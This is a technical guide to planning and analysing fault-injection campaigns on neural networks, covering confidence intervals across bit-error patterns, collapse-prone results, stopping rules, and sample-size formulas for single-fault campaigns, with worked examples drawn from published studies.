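Chance affects a measured accuracy in three ways. The fault pattern is random, the test set is a limited sample of the images the device will process, and training the same network again would produce different weights. Running more trials reduces only the uncertainty from the fault patterns.

If a test set of 10,000 images is run under one pattern of weight faults, every image passes through the same damaged network, so the images are not independent tests of resilience. If the pattern flips a high bit in a sensitive layer, the network can misclassify thousands of images because of that one fault.

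In *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, an 8-bit CIFAR-10 network had an average error of 32.05% over 50 bit error patterns at a BER of 1%, with a standard deviation of 6 points between patterns. If every image had its own pattern, the average over 10,000 images would have a standard deviation of only √(0.3205 × 0.6795 / 10,000), or 0.47 points. Sharing one pattern across all images makes the variance more than 160 times larger, so one trial on 10,000 images estimates the average error about as precisely as 60 images that each have their own pattern.

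A larger test set would not much reduce the variation between random trials. *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks* (2022) plots accuracy against the number of input images, with a separate line for each random seed at the same BER. When the faults are in stored weights, each line in such a plot levels off as the number of images grows, but the lines may level off at different accuracies because each seed produces a different damaged network.

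The test set matters more when the network resists faults well. Stutz and colleagues hardened the same architecture by limiting the magnitude of its weights and injecting bit errors during training. At a BER of 1%, the hardened network averaged 7.41% error, with a standard deviation of 0.29 points. Averaging over 50 error patterns gives its mean error on these test images to within about 0.08 points. For new images, the limited test set adds an uncertainty of up to about 0.5 points, which more trials cannot reduce.

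Their results also suggest how much retraining can change the error. The same training recipe appears twice, with errors of 7.41% and 7.60% at a BER of 1%. These are probably two separately trained networks, because their clean errors also differ (4.90% and 5.06%). The 0.19-point gap is more than twice the 0.08-point margin, which covers only the choice of fault patterns for one trained network.

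Testing a claim about a training method requires several trained networks. *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (Greco, Cena and colleagues, 2025) tested a network that detects anomalies in satellite systems. The researchers trained three models on different splits of the data, ran ten experiments with each of three random seeds, and averaged the results. Each model had 30 runs, but the sample still contained only three trained models.

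### A confidence interval for the mean

Suppose that n trials with independent fault patterns have a mean accuracy A and a standard deviation s. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is

A ± t × s / √n,

where t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. It is close to 1.96 when n is large. With few trials it is larger, because s is then uncertain too. The table gives the half-width, the amount on either side of the mean.

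| Trials | t | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48s |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24s |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72s |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.47s |
| 50 | 2.01 | 0.28s |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.20s |

Going from 3 trials to 10 cuts the half-width of the confidence interval by about 70%. Further trials narrow it more slowly. *Thales* (2022) notes that in random fault sampling, halving the error takes four times as many samples.

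At a BER of 1%, the unhardened network's standard deviation of 6 points gives a 95% confidence interval with a half-width of 14.9 points after 3 trials, 4.3 after 10 and 1.7 after 50. For the hardened network, the half-width is only 0.72 points after 3 trials.

A half-width of h requires roughly (1.96s / h)<sup>2</sup> trials, plus a few more when that number is small. The next table applies this formula to the unhardened network, with h set to one point.

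| BER | Average error | s, in points | Half-width with 50 trials | Trials for a one-point half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.54% | 0.20 | 0.06 | 3 |
| 0.5% | 11.28% | 1.47 | 0.42 | 11 |
| 1% | 32.05% | 6 | 1.7 | about 140 |
| 1.5% | 68.65% | 9.23 | 2.6 | about 330 |

The four rates need about 485 trials in total. Running 330 trials at every rate would take 1,320 and add almost nothing useful at the low rates. The spread also shrinks once most error patterns ruin the network's accuracy. With a more fragile quantization scheme, s rose from 0.32 points at a BER of 0.1% to 6.35 at 1%, then fell to 2.47 at 1.5%, where the error was 87.4%. Most of the trials are therefore needed in the collapse region.

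Stutz and colleagues compared the results from their 50 patterns with results from a million. The unhardened network's average error changed from 32.05% to 31.97%, well within the confidence interval's half-width of 1.7 points. The standard deviation rose from 6 to 6.35 points for this network, and from 0.16 to 0.20 and from 0.11 to 0.15 for two hardened ones. The last increase is larger than normally distributed results would usually produce, which suggests that the first 50 patterns missed rare, unusually damaging ones. All three networks used the same 50 patterns, so the three increases are far from independent evidence.

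*ZOFI* (2019), which injected faults into ordinary programs, reports that researchers usually choose the number of runs arbitrarily. It compared campaigns of 50 to 6,400 runs, repeating each size ten times, and found that the average of the ten repetitions was quite accurate even at 50 runs. But that average uses 500 runs, and the result of a single 50-run campaign varies more.

### When trials either survive or collapse

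The interval works well when results cluster around one value, but results from floating-point networks often do not. In Bhaduri and colleagues' ViT-Tiny campaign, 450 of the 485 failures were catastrophic, so a trial in a BER sweep will tend to end near either the clean accuracy of 97.9% or chance, and a histogram of trials will have two peaks. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) attributes its high standard deviations to the same pattern, in which a few fault locations produce severe errors while most have little effect.

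A simple model can be used to estimate how this affects the number of trials needed. Let q be the chance that a trial contains a critical flip, and assume that any such trial ends at 10% accuracy and every other trial at 97.9%. The mean accuracy is then 97.9 − 87.9q, and the standard deviation is 87.9√(q(1 − q)). The values of q below come from the earlier estimate for ViT-Tiny.

| BER | q | Mean accuracy | s, in points | Trials for a one-point half-width |
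|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−8</sup> | 5% | 93.5% | 19 | about 1,400 |
| 10<sup>−7</sup> | 40% | 62.7% | 43 | about 7,100 |
| 3 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 79% | 28.5% | 36 | about 4,900 |
| 10<sup>−6</sup> | 99.4% | 10.5% | 7 | about 180 |

At a BER of 10<sup>−7</sup>, the mean accuracy is 62.7%, but in this model no trial has an accuracy near that. About three devices in five would work normally and the other two would be useless. An engineer who read the mean as typical behaviour would wrongly expect a mediocre classifier.

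With few trials, the normal interval can also be badly wrong. At a BER of 10<sup>−8</sup>, ten trials have a 60% chance of containing no collapse. In that case s is almost zero, and the interval is a narrow range around 97.9%, although the true mean is 93.5%. A nominal 95% interval would therefore miss the true mean at least 60% of the time. Even with 50 trials, about one campaign in 13 would contain no collapse.

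For results like these, it is better to estimate the proportion of trials that collapse and give it its own confidence interval. If none of n trials collapses, the upper 95% confidence limit on the collapse rate q is about 3/n, so 50 trials without a collapse are still compatible with a rate of 6%. The average accuracy of the trials that do not collapse is a separate number and varies much less.

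The same applies to 8-bit networks with rare collapses. In *Rotated Robustness*, OPT-125M had a failure rate of 5.2%, so a campaign of ten trials would have had a 59% chance of recording no failures.

### Pilot runs and stopping rules

The designer does not know s in advance, so the usual first step is to run a pilot of 10 to 20 trials at each rate. Each network needs its own pilot. In Baradaran and colleagues' tests of DeiT-Tiny, another small vision transformer, the unprotected network's accuracy varied widely between trials at a BER of 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. With their parity protection, similar variation appeared only at 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. Running the extra trials at the same rates for both versions would waste many of them.

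A pilot gives only a rough estimate of s. With ten trials and normally distributed results, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. The required number of trials grows with s<sup>2</sup>, so it could be more than three times the number first calculated.

Stein's two-stage method allows for this by keeping the pilot's larger t value. If ten pilot trials give an s of 6 points, a one-point half-width needs (2.262 × 6)<sup>2</sup>, or about 184 trials including the pilot, instead of 140. The final interval uses the pilot's s, and its 95% coverage is exact for normally distributed results.

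Another option is sequential stopping, in which the engineer adds trials until the confidence interval is narrow enough. Baradaran and colleagues adjusted their trial counts as they went to ensure a 95% confidence level. A stopping rule also needs a margin of error, because three trials can give a valid 95% interval that is 30 points wide.

Sequential stopping can end a campaign too early if the first trials happen to go well. Suppose an engineer checks the half-width after every trial from the fifth onwards and stops when it falls below one point. If 5% of trials collapse, the first five will all be good in 77% of campaigns, and the engineer will stop at once and report almost perfect resilience. A minimum of 60 trials would reduce the chance of seeing no collapse to under 5%. It also helps to fix the rule in advance and check only at a few set points, such as 60, 120 and 240 trials.

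Stopping the trials as soon as two networks appear to differ makes a false difference more likely. If the networks are equally resilient, a single test at the 5% level wrongly shows a difference one time in 20. Testing at ten evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant result raises that to nearly one time in five.

The number of trials can change a measure of resilience. Baradaran and colleagues compare bit positions by the highest BER that causes no loss of accuracy, as judged by a 95% confidence interval. Fewer trials give wider intervals, so if "no loss" means that the interval still contains the clean accuracy, a smaller campaign tends to yield a higher tolerable BER. The figures are then comparable only when the trial counts are similar or when the rule also sets a maximum interval width.

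### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap interval does not require a normal distribution. To compute it, the program draws n results at random from the n completed trials, with repeats allowed, and takes their mean. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the means. This needs no further fault injection, and the interval can be lopsided, as it should be when most trials are near clean accuracy and a few are near chance.

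The program has to resample whole trials. If it resampled individual image results as if they were independent, it would repeat the mistake of counting 10,000 images as 10,000 tests, and the interval for the network with an s of 6 points would be about 13 times too narrow. If the log contains every prediction, the program can resample both trials and images, so that the interval also includes the uncertainty from the test set.

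The bootstrap cannot make up for a small sample. If none of ten trials collapsed, none of the resampled sets will contain a collapse. Even when results are roughly normal, the simple bootstrap interval is about 18% narrower than the t interval at ten trials. The bootstrap is most useful with 50 or more trials that include several of each outcome.

### Comparing two networks on the same patterns

When two networks share their fault patterns, the analysis should use the difference within each pair of trials. The engineer subtracts one accuracy from the other for every pattern, then applies the same interval to the differences. Their standard deviation is

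s<sub>d</sub> = √(s<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + s<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> − 2r s<sub>1</sub>s<sub>2</sub>),

where r is the correlation between the two networks' results. A higher r gives a narrower interval.

Two networks in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* illustrate the gain from pairing. One had clipped weights, and the other was also trained with bit errors at a rate of 0.01%. At a BER of 1%, their average errors were 9.44% and 9.63%, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.9 points. If the two sets of 50 trials are treated as unrelated, the difference of 0.19 points has a half-width of 0.32, so it could easily be chance. If r were 0.8, the paired half-width would be 0.15, which is smaller than the difference. This holds for any r above about 0.68. The paper does not give r, but anyone with the results for each error pattern could calculate it.

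Even a clear paired difference would apply only to those two trained networks. The gap of 0.19 points is the same size as the gap between what appear to be two training runs of a single recipe, so it is little evidence of which training method is better.

When results are two-peaked, the patterns that help compare two networks are those that make only one of them collapse. Suppose that network A collapses in 40 of 100 trials and network B in 25. Without pairing, this is moderate evidence that B is more robust, with a p-value of about 0.02. If A also collapses under all 25 patterns that make B collapse, then the networks differ on 15 patterns, and A is the one that collapses in all 15. If the networks were equally robust, a split this lopsided would occur in about one in 16,000 campaigns.

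A search that picks the best of many candidates partly selects for lucky fault patterns, so the winner's measured accuracy loss tends to be too low. *RAPID-DNN* runs such a search for the best way to divide a network between devices, with the average accuracy loss over repeated trials as one of its objectives. If s is 6 points and each candidate gets 50 separate trials, the best of 20 equally good candidates would look about 1.6 points better than it is. Testing all candidates on the same patterns reduces this bias, and testing the winner on new patterns removes it from the final figure.

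### How many trials researchers run

Recent practice ranges from three repetitions to about a hundred.

| Study | Repetitions at each setting | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Vinck and colleagues | 3 | 2.48s |
| Greco and colleagues | 10 for each of 3 seeds | 0.37s per model |
| Stutz and colleagues | 50 | 0.28s |
| Bacellar and colleagues | About 100 | 0.20s |
| Baradaran and colleagues | Adaptive | Not stated |

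Each of the three repetitions in Vinck and colleagues' study covers many fault patterns, because the injector picks new fault locations before each forward pass. If each pass handles 100 images, one run through a 10,000-image test set uses 100 patterns, and the average for that run is already fairly stable. The s in the table is then the spread between these run averages, which is small.

This estimates mean accuracy efficiently and suits brief faults that affect one inference. But when weights stay corrupted, it hides the variation between devices. The average could be the same whether 5% of devices fail completely or every device becomes slightly less accurate.

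The hundred trials that Bacellar and colleagues ran are more than enough for their lookup-table networks, which showed no measurable loss at bit error rates up to 10<sup>−4</sup>, but may be too few for the floating-point versions. If those collapse all-or-nothing, as ViT-Tiny does, s could reach 44 points and the half-width nearly 9. That is precise enough to find the range of bit error rates where accuracy collapses, but not to rank two networks within it. The team used simple fully connected networks for most comparisons because dense sweeps with this many trials on larger convolutional networks would have taken too much computation.

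### A guarantee that ignores the spread

All the intervals above rely on the observed trials to show how much results vary. An appendix to *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* derives a limit that does not. For n independent fault patterns and m independent test images, the true expected error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, below the measured error plus

√(ln((m + 1)/δ) / m) × (√n + √m) / √n.

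The proof divides the deviation into a part due to the patterns and a part due to the images. It bounds each part with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded values is likely to stray from its expected value. For the patterns, the proof applies the inequality to every image separately and adds up the chances of failure, which is why m appears inside the logarithm. It then splits the deviation so that both parts shrink at the same rate.

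With 10,000 test images, a million patterns and δ = 0.01, the extra term is 4.1 points. (The appendix prints δ as 0.99, but 0.01 gives 4.1 points and matches the 99% probability stated with the experiment.) With the 50 patterns of the main experiments, the term is 56 points, which is too large to be useful. The term also depends on the size of the test set, and Stutz and colleagues note that 100,000 images would reduce the million-pattern figure to 1.7 points.

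The formula is looser than necessary for an engineer who wants only the average error. Applying the standard form of Hoeffding's inequality to whole trials, instead of to each image, reduces the term to about 1.8 percentage points for a million patterns and 25 percentage points for 50 patterns.

Even 25 points is far wider than the 1.7-point half-width from the t interval, because the guarantee has to hold for any network, including one whose trials all end at either 0% or 100%. It requires only that the patterns be independent of one another, so the bits within a pattern can be clustered or aligned in columns. For a network with two-peaked results and few trials, the wider interval reflects the uncertainty better than a narrow normal interval.

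### A budget for one sweep

The total compute time of a sweep is the number of trials multiplied by the time per trial, which depends largely on the number of test images. Researchers have long saved time by using fewer images. For example, *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), which flipped bits one at a time in 19 networks, estimated accuracy on a sizeable subset of the validation images.

Testing fewer images per trial loses little precision in the collapse region. For the 8-bit network with an s of 6 points, testing 1,000 random images per trial instead of 10,000 requires only about 5% more trials, because most of the variation comes from the fault patterns. For the hardened network, whose s is 0.29 points, the same change requires about five times as many trials. A sensible plan is to use the full test set on the plateaus, where few trials are enough, and a subset in the collapse region.

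When every trial uses the same subset of images, as in Bhaduri and colleagues' work, the sampling error of that subset never averages out. In their ViT-Small campaign, which used 128 images and had a clean accuracy of 91%, that error can reach about 5 points in either direction. This hardly affects a count of catastrophic failures, which is what they wanted, but it would distort an accuracy curve. Drawing a new random subset for each trial avoids the problem.

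The budget below is for ViT-Tiny with all 32 bits eligible, and it assumes 10 seconds per trial of 1,000 images, the figure from Bhaduri and colleagues. The target is a 95% confidence interval with a half-width of at most five percentage points. In the worst case the standard deviation across trials, s, is 44 points, so each rate in the collapse region needs about 300 trials.

| Stage | Rates | Trials per rate | Total trials | Time |
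|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse sweep, 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> | 5 | 5 | 25 | 4 minutes |
| Pilot in the collapse region | 8 | 20 | 160 | 27 minutes |
| Main trials in the collapse region | 8 | 280 | 2,240 | 6.2 hours |
| Plateaus | 4 | 50 | 200 | 33 minutes |
| Total | | | 2,625 | 7.3 hours |

The eight rates run from 10<sup>−8</sup> to 5.6 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, with four per factor of ten. If the spread in the pilot is smaller at some rates, the engineer can move trials from those rates to the others.

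A half-width of one point at the same eight rates would take about 34,000 trials, or nearly four days. A half-width of five points is enough to locate a collapse that spans almost 90 points. Comparing two protection methods may require the finer estimate, though testing both on the same fault patterns achieves it with fewer trials.

The number of trials is a less pressing question for smaller networks because each trial runs faster. Bires and colleagues completed 753,050 weight injections on ResNet8, a very small convolutional network, in 14 hours and 34 minutes, or about 0.07 seconds each. At that speed, the five-point sweep would take about three minutes and the one-point sweep about 40 minutes.

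## How many single faults to inject for a stated margin of error

A single-fault campaign estimates a proportion, the failure rate. The spread of that estimate follows from the proportion's value and the sample size, so an engineer can calculate how many faults to inject before starting the campaign. The standard reference for the calculation is *Statistical Fault Injection* (2009), in which Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues objected that published campaigns sampled faults at random without ever stating the uncertainty. This criticism was slightly too harsh, since Cukier, Powell and colleagues had already studied confidence limits for fault injection in *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection* (1999). The 2009 formula is short and easy to apply, and researchers now use it widely for neural networks.

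### The sample-size formula

Suppose that a network has N possible faults and that a fraction p of them cause a failure. Here p is the failure rate, written f earlier, not a bit error rate. An engineer injects n different faults, with every fault equally likely to be chosen. If n is much smaller than N, the measured failure rate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p) / n). If n is a large part of N, few faults remain untested, and this standard deviation is multiplied by √((N − n) / (N − 1)), the finite population correction. The correction is zero when n equals N, because every fault has been tested.

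The margin of error e is t standard deviations:

e = t × √(p(1 − p) / n) × √((N − n) / (N − 1)).

The value of t sets the confidence level. It is 1.96 for 95%, 2.576 for 99% and 3.29 for 99.9%. (The 3.09 that Ruospo and colleagues list for 99.9% in their 2025 paper on iterative sampling actually gives 99.8%.) Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

n = N / (1 + e<sup>2</sup>(N − 1) / (t<sup>2</sup>p(1 − p))).

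Both e and p are fractions, so a margin of one percentage point is e = 0.01. The engineer does not know p in advance, so the cautious choice is p = 0.5, which maximizes p(1 − p). The margin then cannot be wider than planned, whatever the true failure rate.

For a very large N, the formula reduces to t<sup>2</sup>p(1 − p) / e<sup>2</sup>. At 99% confidence and a one-point margin, that is 2.576<sup>2</sup> × 0.25 / 0.01<sup>2</sup>, or about 16,600 faults. The table uses t = 2.58, the rounded value in Ruospo and colleagues' papers. Its last row gives the population that an earlier team counted for one program on an Itanium-class processor.

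| Fault population | N | Faults to inject |
|---|---|---|
| First layer of ResNet-20 | 27,648 | 10,389 |
| One of the largest layers of ResNet-20 | 2,359,296 | 16,524 |
| All weights of ResNet-20 | 17,174,144 | 16,625 |
| All weights of MobileNetV2 | 141,029,376 | 16,639 |
| Bit flips during a processor run | 150 trillion | 16,641 |

Once there are more than a few million possible faults, the size of the network hardly affects how many to inject, just as a poll of a large country needs hardly more people than a poll of a small one. A rough estimate of N is therefore good enough. This helps with transient faults, for which N also has to include every moment at which the fault could occur (Ruospo et al., 2023).

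An error in N, the number of possible faults, matters more in a small layer than in the whole network. Bhaduri and colleagues set N to the number of parameters in ViT-Tiny, 5.5 million, although each parameter has 32 bits that can flip. For the whole network, the correct N would have added only 48 faults to their 16,538. But the final normalization layer has only 384 parameters, with 12,288 possible flips. Their 95% interval for its failure rate, 7.43% to 14.80%, matches N = 384, which would mean they tested 42% of the population. With N = 12,288, the same results give a wider interval of about 6.3% to 15.9%.

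### Checking the samples against every fault

The exhaustive campaigns that Ruospo and colleagues ran on ResNet-20 and MobileNetV2 in 2023, described earlier, show whether samples of this size work. They tested every stuck-at fault on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Without faults, accuracy was 91.7% for ResNet-20 and 92.01% for MobileNetV2.

They then applied the formula at three levels of detail, all with a one-point margin, 99% confidence and p = 0.5. The times in the table are estimates based on the average speed of the 37-day exhaustive campaign on ResNet-20.

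| Population the formula is applied to | ResNet-20 faults | Share of all faults | Time | MobileNetV2 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole network | 16,625 | 0.1% | 52 minutes | 16,639 |
| Each layer | 307,650 | 1.8% | 16 hours | 838,988 |
| Each bit position in each layer | 4,885,760 | 28% | 10.5 days | 14,894,400 |

The last row needs so many faults because ResNet-20 has 20 layers and 32 bit positions, which makes 640 separate populations, many of them small. In the first layer, each bit position has only 864 possible faults, and the formula requires 821 of them. A fourth version, which lowers p for bits that look harmless, needs far fewer faults.

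Ruospo and colleagues compared the samples by calculating the margin of error within each layer and averaging it over the layers. For ResNet-20, the average was 1.57 points with the network-wide sample, 0.19 with the per-layer sample and 0.06 with the per-bit sample. For MobileNetV2, which has 54 layers, the average was 3.28 points with the network-wide sample. The network-wide sample was planned for a margin of one point, but its average margin within layers was larger than that for both networks.

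### Can a network-wide sample rank layers and bits?

Ruospo and colleagues conclude that a network-wide sample gives a valid failure rate for the network as a whole, but not for individual layers or bits. The sample-size formula assumes Bernoulli trials, which are yes-or-no trials with the same probability of success, and layers and bits are known to fail at different rates. The paper compares the problem to a police seat-belt check, where one probability is enough if all drivers are treated alike, but drivers under 20 may need a different one from drivers in their fifties.

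Their advice to sample each layer separately is sound, but unequal probabilities do not justify it. The chance that a fault drawn at random from the whole network is critical equals the overall failure rate, however unevenly the critical faults are spread across the layers. The faults that land in one layer are likewise a random sample of that layer and give an unbiased estimate of its failure rate. Probabilities also differ within every group, because the effect of a flip also depends on the stored value, so taken strictly, the argument would also rule out the per-bit samples.

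A network-wide sample includes too few faults in the small layers. The table gives the margin of error at 99% confidence for each layer, based on its share of the 16,625 faults and an assumed failure rate of 1.16% in every layer.

| Weights in the layer | Number of such layers | Faults in each | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 432 | 1 | 27 | 5.3 |
| 640 | 1 | 40 | 4.4 |
| 2,304 | 6 | 143 | 2.3 |
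| 4,608 | 1 | 285 | 1.6 |
| About 9,216 | 5 | about 571 | 1.2 |
| 18,432 | 1 | 1,142 | 0.8 |
| 36,864 | 5 | 2,284 | 0.6 |

The average over the 20 layers is 1.7 points, close to the 1.57 that Ruospo and colleagues measured. The same calculation for their per-layer sample gives 0.21 points, compared with a measured 0.19. The number of faults in each layer is thus enough to explain the missed target. (The calculation does not fit the 0.01 points they print for MobileNetV2's per-layer sample, which should be about 0.2.)

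Even the network-wide sample meets the one-point target for six layers of ResNet-20. Its estimates for bit positions are more precise still, since each position receives about 520 faults. In the exhaustive results, which Ruospo and colleagues broke down by bit in 2025, bits 0 to 19 caused no failures and bit 30 had a failure rate close to 50%. Practically any sample with 520 faults per bit would show bit 30 with the highest failure rate. The same sample is far too small for estimates of single bits within single layers, because the 640 groups receive an average of 26 faults each, and those in the first layer receive fewer than one.

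An engineer can therefore count the faults in each group and inject more where there are too few. The extra injections over-represent the small groups, so the engineer then needs to weight the groups when calculating the overall failure rate.

Ranking groups by failure rate takes more faults than estimating each group's rate. Bhaduri and colleagues injected about 280 flips into each of ViT-Tiny's 12 transformer blocks, so the failure rates given earlier, 1.79% to 4.29%, correspond to 5 to 12 failures per block. They warn against reading much into small differences in rank, but they see a more stable gap between blocks 2 to 5 and the rest, and suggest that the middle of the network may be a bottleneck.

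The failure counts give little support for that gap. If all 12 blocks had the network-wide rate of 2.93%, the highest and lowest blocks would differ by about nine failures on average by chance alone, and the observed difference is seven. The four highest blocks are neighbours, which would happen by chance about one time in 55. This is the only hint of a real pattern, but nobody predicted it in advance, so it needs testing on a fresh sample. If two blocks really had rates of 4.29% and 1.79%, an engineer would need about 740 flips in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level.

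### Why one point is too wide for a 1% failure rate

In the exhaustive campaigns, the true failure rates were 1.16% for ResNet-20 and 1.11% for MobileNetV2. A margin of one percentage point around 1.16% runs from 0.16% to 2.16%, so the upper end is more than 13 times the lower. Any forecast of in-service failures based on this rate is uncertain by the same factor. For this reason, Ruospo and colleagues recommend small margins in safety-critical work, and they tested margins of 0.1 and 0.01 points as well as 1 point.

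A campaign planned with p = 0.5 achieves a smaller margin of error than the one it was planned for if the true rate is far from 50%. At a true rate of 1.16%, the 16,625 faults give a margin of 0.21 percentage points, which is 18% of the rate. The engineer loses this extra precision by putting a realistic p into the formula and leaving the target margin at one point. With p = 0.0116, the formula gives a sample of only about 760 faults, of which about nine would cause failures. In an example from the 2025 paper, a campaign that adjusted p as it went stopped after 876 faults with an estimate of 1.28% and a margin of 0.98 points. That margin met the target, but the resulting interval runs from 0.3% to nearly 2.3%.

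It is often more useful to set the margin as a fraction of the failure rate. If that fraction is r, then e = rp, and for a large population the formula becomes

n ≈ t<sup>2</sup>(1 − p) / (r<sup>2</sup>p).

The table applies it with r = 10% and 99% confidence.

| True failure rate | Faults to inject | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,000 | 600 |
| 2.93% (ViT-Tiny) | 22,000 | 640 |
| 1.16% (ResNet-20) | 57,000 | 660 |
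| 0.1% | 660,000 | 660 |
| 0.01% | 6.6 million | 660 |

When failures are rare, precision depends almost entirely on how many the campaign observes. The relative margin of error is roughly t divided by the square root of that number. ViT-Tiny's network-wide campaign observed 485 failures, so its relative margin at 99% confidence is 2.576 / √485, or about 12%, which agrees with the published margin of 0.34 points on a rate of 2.93%. A campaign with ten failures has a relative margin of about 60% even at 95% confidence, no matter how many harmless faults it also injected.

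Injecting 57,000 faults into ResNet-20 would take about three hours at the speed of the exhaustive campaign. A more robust network needs more injections to measure its failure rate with the same relative precision. If a protection method cuts the failure rate to a tenth, measuring the new rate takes about ten times as many.

### Intervals for rare failures

The formula treats the number of failures as roughly normally distributed. According to the 2025 paper on iterative sampling, 30 or more observations are enough for this. Bhaduri and colleagues require at least five failures and five non-failures. Their stricter rule is the better guide here because, at a failure rate of 1.16%, a sample of 30 faults contains 0.35 failures on average, and it takes about 430 faults to expect five.

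With few failures, the Wilson interval is more reliable. For x failures in n injections, and with p̂ = x / n, it is

(p̂ + t<sup>2</sup>/2n ± t × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + t<sup>2</sup>/4n<sup>2</sup>)) / (1 + t<sup>2</sup>/n).

The interval contains every possible true rate within t standard deviations of the measured rate, with the standard deviation calculated from the possible true rate instead of the measured one. It cannot go below zero, and its width stays above zero even when the campaign finds no failures. The table compares 95% intervals. The first two rows are hypothetical results for the 27 faults that the network-wide sample put in ResNet-20's first layer, and the other rows are ViT-Tiny results.

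| Failures | Injections | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 12.5% |
| 1 | 27 | −3.4% to 10.8% | 0.7% to 18.3% |
| 8 (exponent bits 23–29) | 1,421 | 0.17% to 0.95% | 0.29% to 1.11% |
| 485 (whole network) | 16,538 | 2.68% to 3.19% | 2.69% to 3.20% |

With hundreds of failures, the choice of interval makes no practical difference. With eight, the normal interval is too low at both ends.

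When a campaign finds no failures, the 3/n limit given earlier for trials without a collapse, known as the rule of three, also applies. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n random faults include no failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n, or about 3/n. For 99% confidence the limit is about 4.6/n. The Wilson interval has a slightly higher upper end because it divides the 5% between two sides.

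None of the 115 mantissa flips in ViT-Tiny caused a failure, which gives an upper limit of 2.6% on their failure rate. Because the mantissa holds 23 of the 32 bits, it would contribute 1.9 points to the network's failure rate at that limit, so these 115 flips alone are too few to show that mantissa flips are harmless. Bhaduri and colleagues' larger test on ViT-Small, with no failures in 4,600 flips, gives a limit of 0.065%. At that limit, mantissa flips would contribute less than 0.05 points of that network's 3.18% failure rate. This limit applies to the mantissa as a whole. If they spread the flips evenly, each bit received 200, and the limit for the highest mantissa bit alone is 1.5%.

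Only an exhaustive campaign can establish that a failure rate is exactly zero. Ruospo and colleagues report no failures in bits 0 to 19 of ResNet-20 or in any mantissa bit of MobileNetV2, and even that result holds only for those weights and test images.

### Counting faults or fault-image pairs

The formula gives the number of independent draws, so the engineer has to decide what one draw is. The tool by Gräfe and colleagues lets the user choose whether a weight fault lasts for one image, one batch or the whole test set. A fault is one draw however many images share it, just as a fault pattern is one draw in a sweep. Ten faults that each stay in place for 10,000 images produce 100,000 predictions but only ten draws, far fewer than the 57,000 needed for a 10% relative margin. If 1.16% of faults are critical, a sample of ten contains no critical fault 89% of the time.

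Bhaduri and colleagues treat each fault as the sampling unit and record one result per flip. This suits weights because they stay corrupted. For activations, whose values depend on the image, Bires and colleagues use the fault-image pair as the unit and check whether the top-1 prediction changed.

Ruospo and colleagues' results seem to fall between the two. They describe the failure rate as a percentage of faults, but the example in the 2025 paper has a rate of 1.32% after 670 faults, which would be 8.8 faults. The most likely explanation is that they average over images, so a fault that changes 40% of the predictions counts as 0.4 of a failure. Their sample sizes are still valid. Values between 0 and 1 cannot vary more than yes-or-no outcomes with the same average, so the formula can only overstate the margin.

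Running many images per fault adds little precision to the average. In ResNet-20, one stuck-at fault in 64 forces bit 30 to 1. If these faults change 74% of the predictions and all others change none, which gives the overall rate of 1.16%, the variance between faults is 26% lower than for yes-or-no outcomes. A 10% relative margin then takes about 42,000 faults if each runs on all 10,000 images, or 420 million predictions, and 57,000 faults if each runs on one random image. Processors handle images in batches, so the difference in time is smaller, but single-image runs still take much less computation to estimate the average.

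Single-image runs cannot show how the damage is distributed across faults. The same 1.16% could come from a few faults that corrupt every prediction or from many that each corrupt one prediction in 86. A designer who needs to know which faults disable the device has to run many images for each fault.

The measured failure rate also depends on the number of images if a fault counts as critical when it changes any prediction in the test set. A fault that changes one prediction in a thousand has about a 4% chance of counting as critical with 37 images, and is almost certain to count with 10,000. Two campaigns with test sets of different sizes would therefore report different failure rates for the same network.

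In their 2025 review, Ruospo and colleagues used few images so that they could inject more faults. They injected between about 7,100 and 9,600 stuck-at faults per layer, enough for a margin of error of one percentage point at 95% confidence, but used only 37 images for a small digit classifier and seven for a version of the object detector YOLO. In every layer, more faults were harmful on one of the seven images, a crowded scene of horses, than on any of the others. The margin of error doesn't account for this variation between images, because it covers only the sampling of faults.

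Campaigns also differ in which images they count. SDC-1 includes every changed prediction, even when the fault-free prediction was wrong. Greco and colleagues count only samples that the network classifies correctly without faults. They calculate one rate on a fixed set of samples shared by all models and another on each model's own set of correctly classified samples. The first rate is directly comparable between models, but differences in the second can come partly from the samples.

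## Getting the same precision from fewer injections

The sample-size formula gives the largest number of injections when p, the probability that a fault causes a failure, is 0.5. That is the cautious choice for a group of faults that nobody has tested, but few groups in a floating-point network are that uncertain. Flips in the low mantissa bits almost never cause a failure and flips of bit 30 usually do, so thousands of injections into either group add little information.

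The standard remedy is stratified sampling, in which the engineer divides the fault population into groups, samples each group separately and combines the results. Suppose that group k contains a share W<sub>k</sub> of all the faults and has failure rate p<sub>k</sub>. For a fixed total number of injections, the combined estimate is most precise when the sample from each group is proportional to

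W<sub>k</sub> × √(p<sub>k</sub>(1 − p<sub>k</sub>)).

This rule is called Neyman allocation, and *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) traces it to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman. The rule requires the failure rates that the campaign is supposed to measure, so in practice the engineer has to start from a guess. A wrong guess does not bias the estimate as long as every group receives some faults, but it can make the estimate much less precise than planned.

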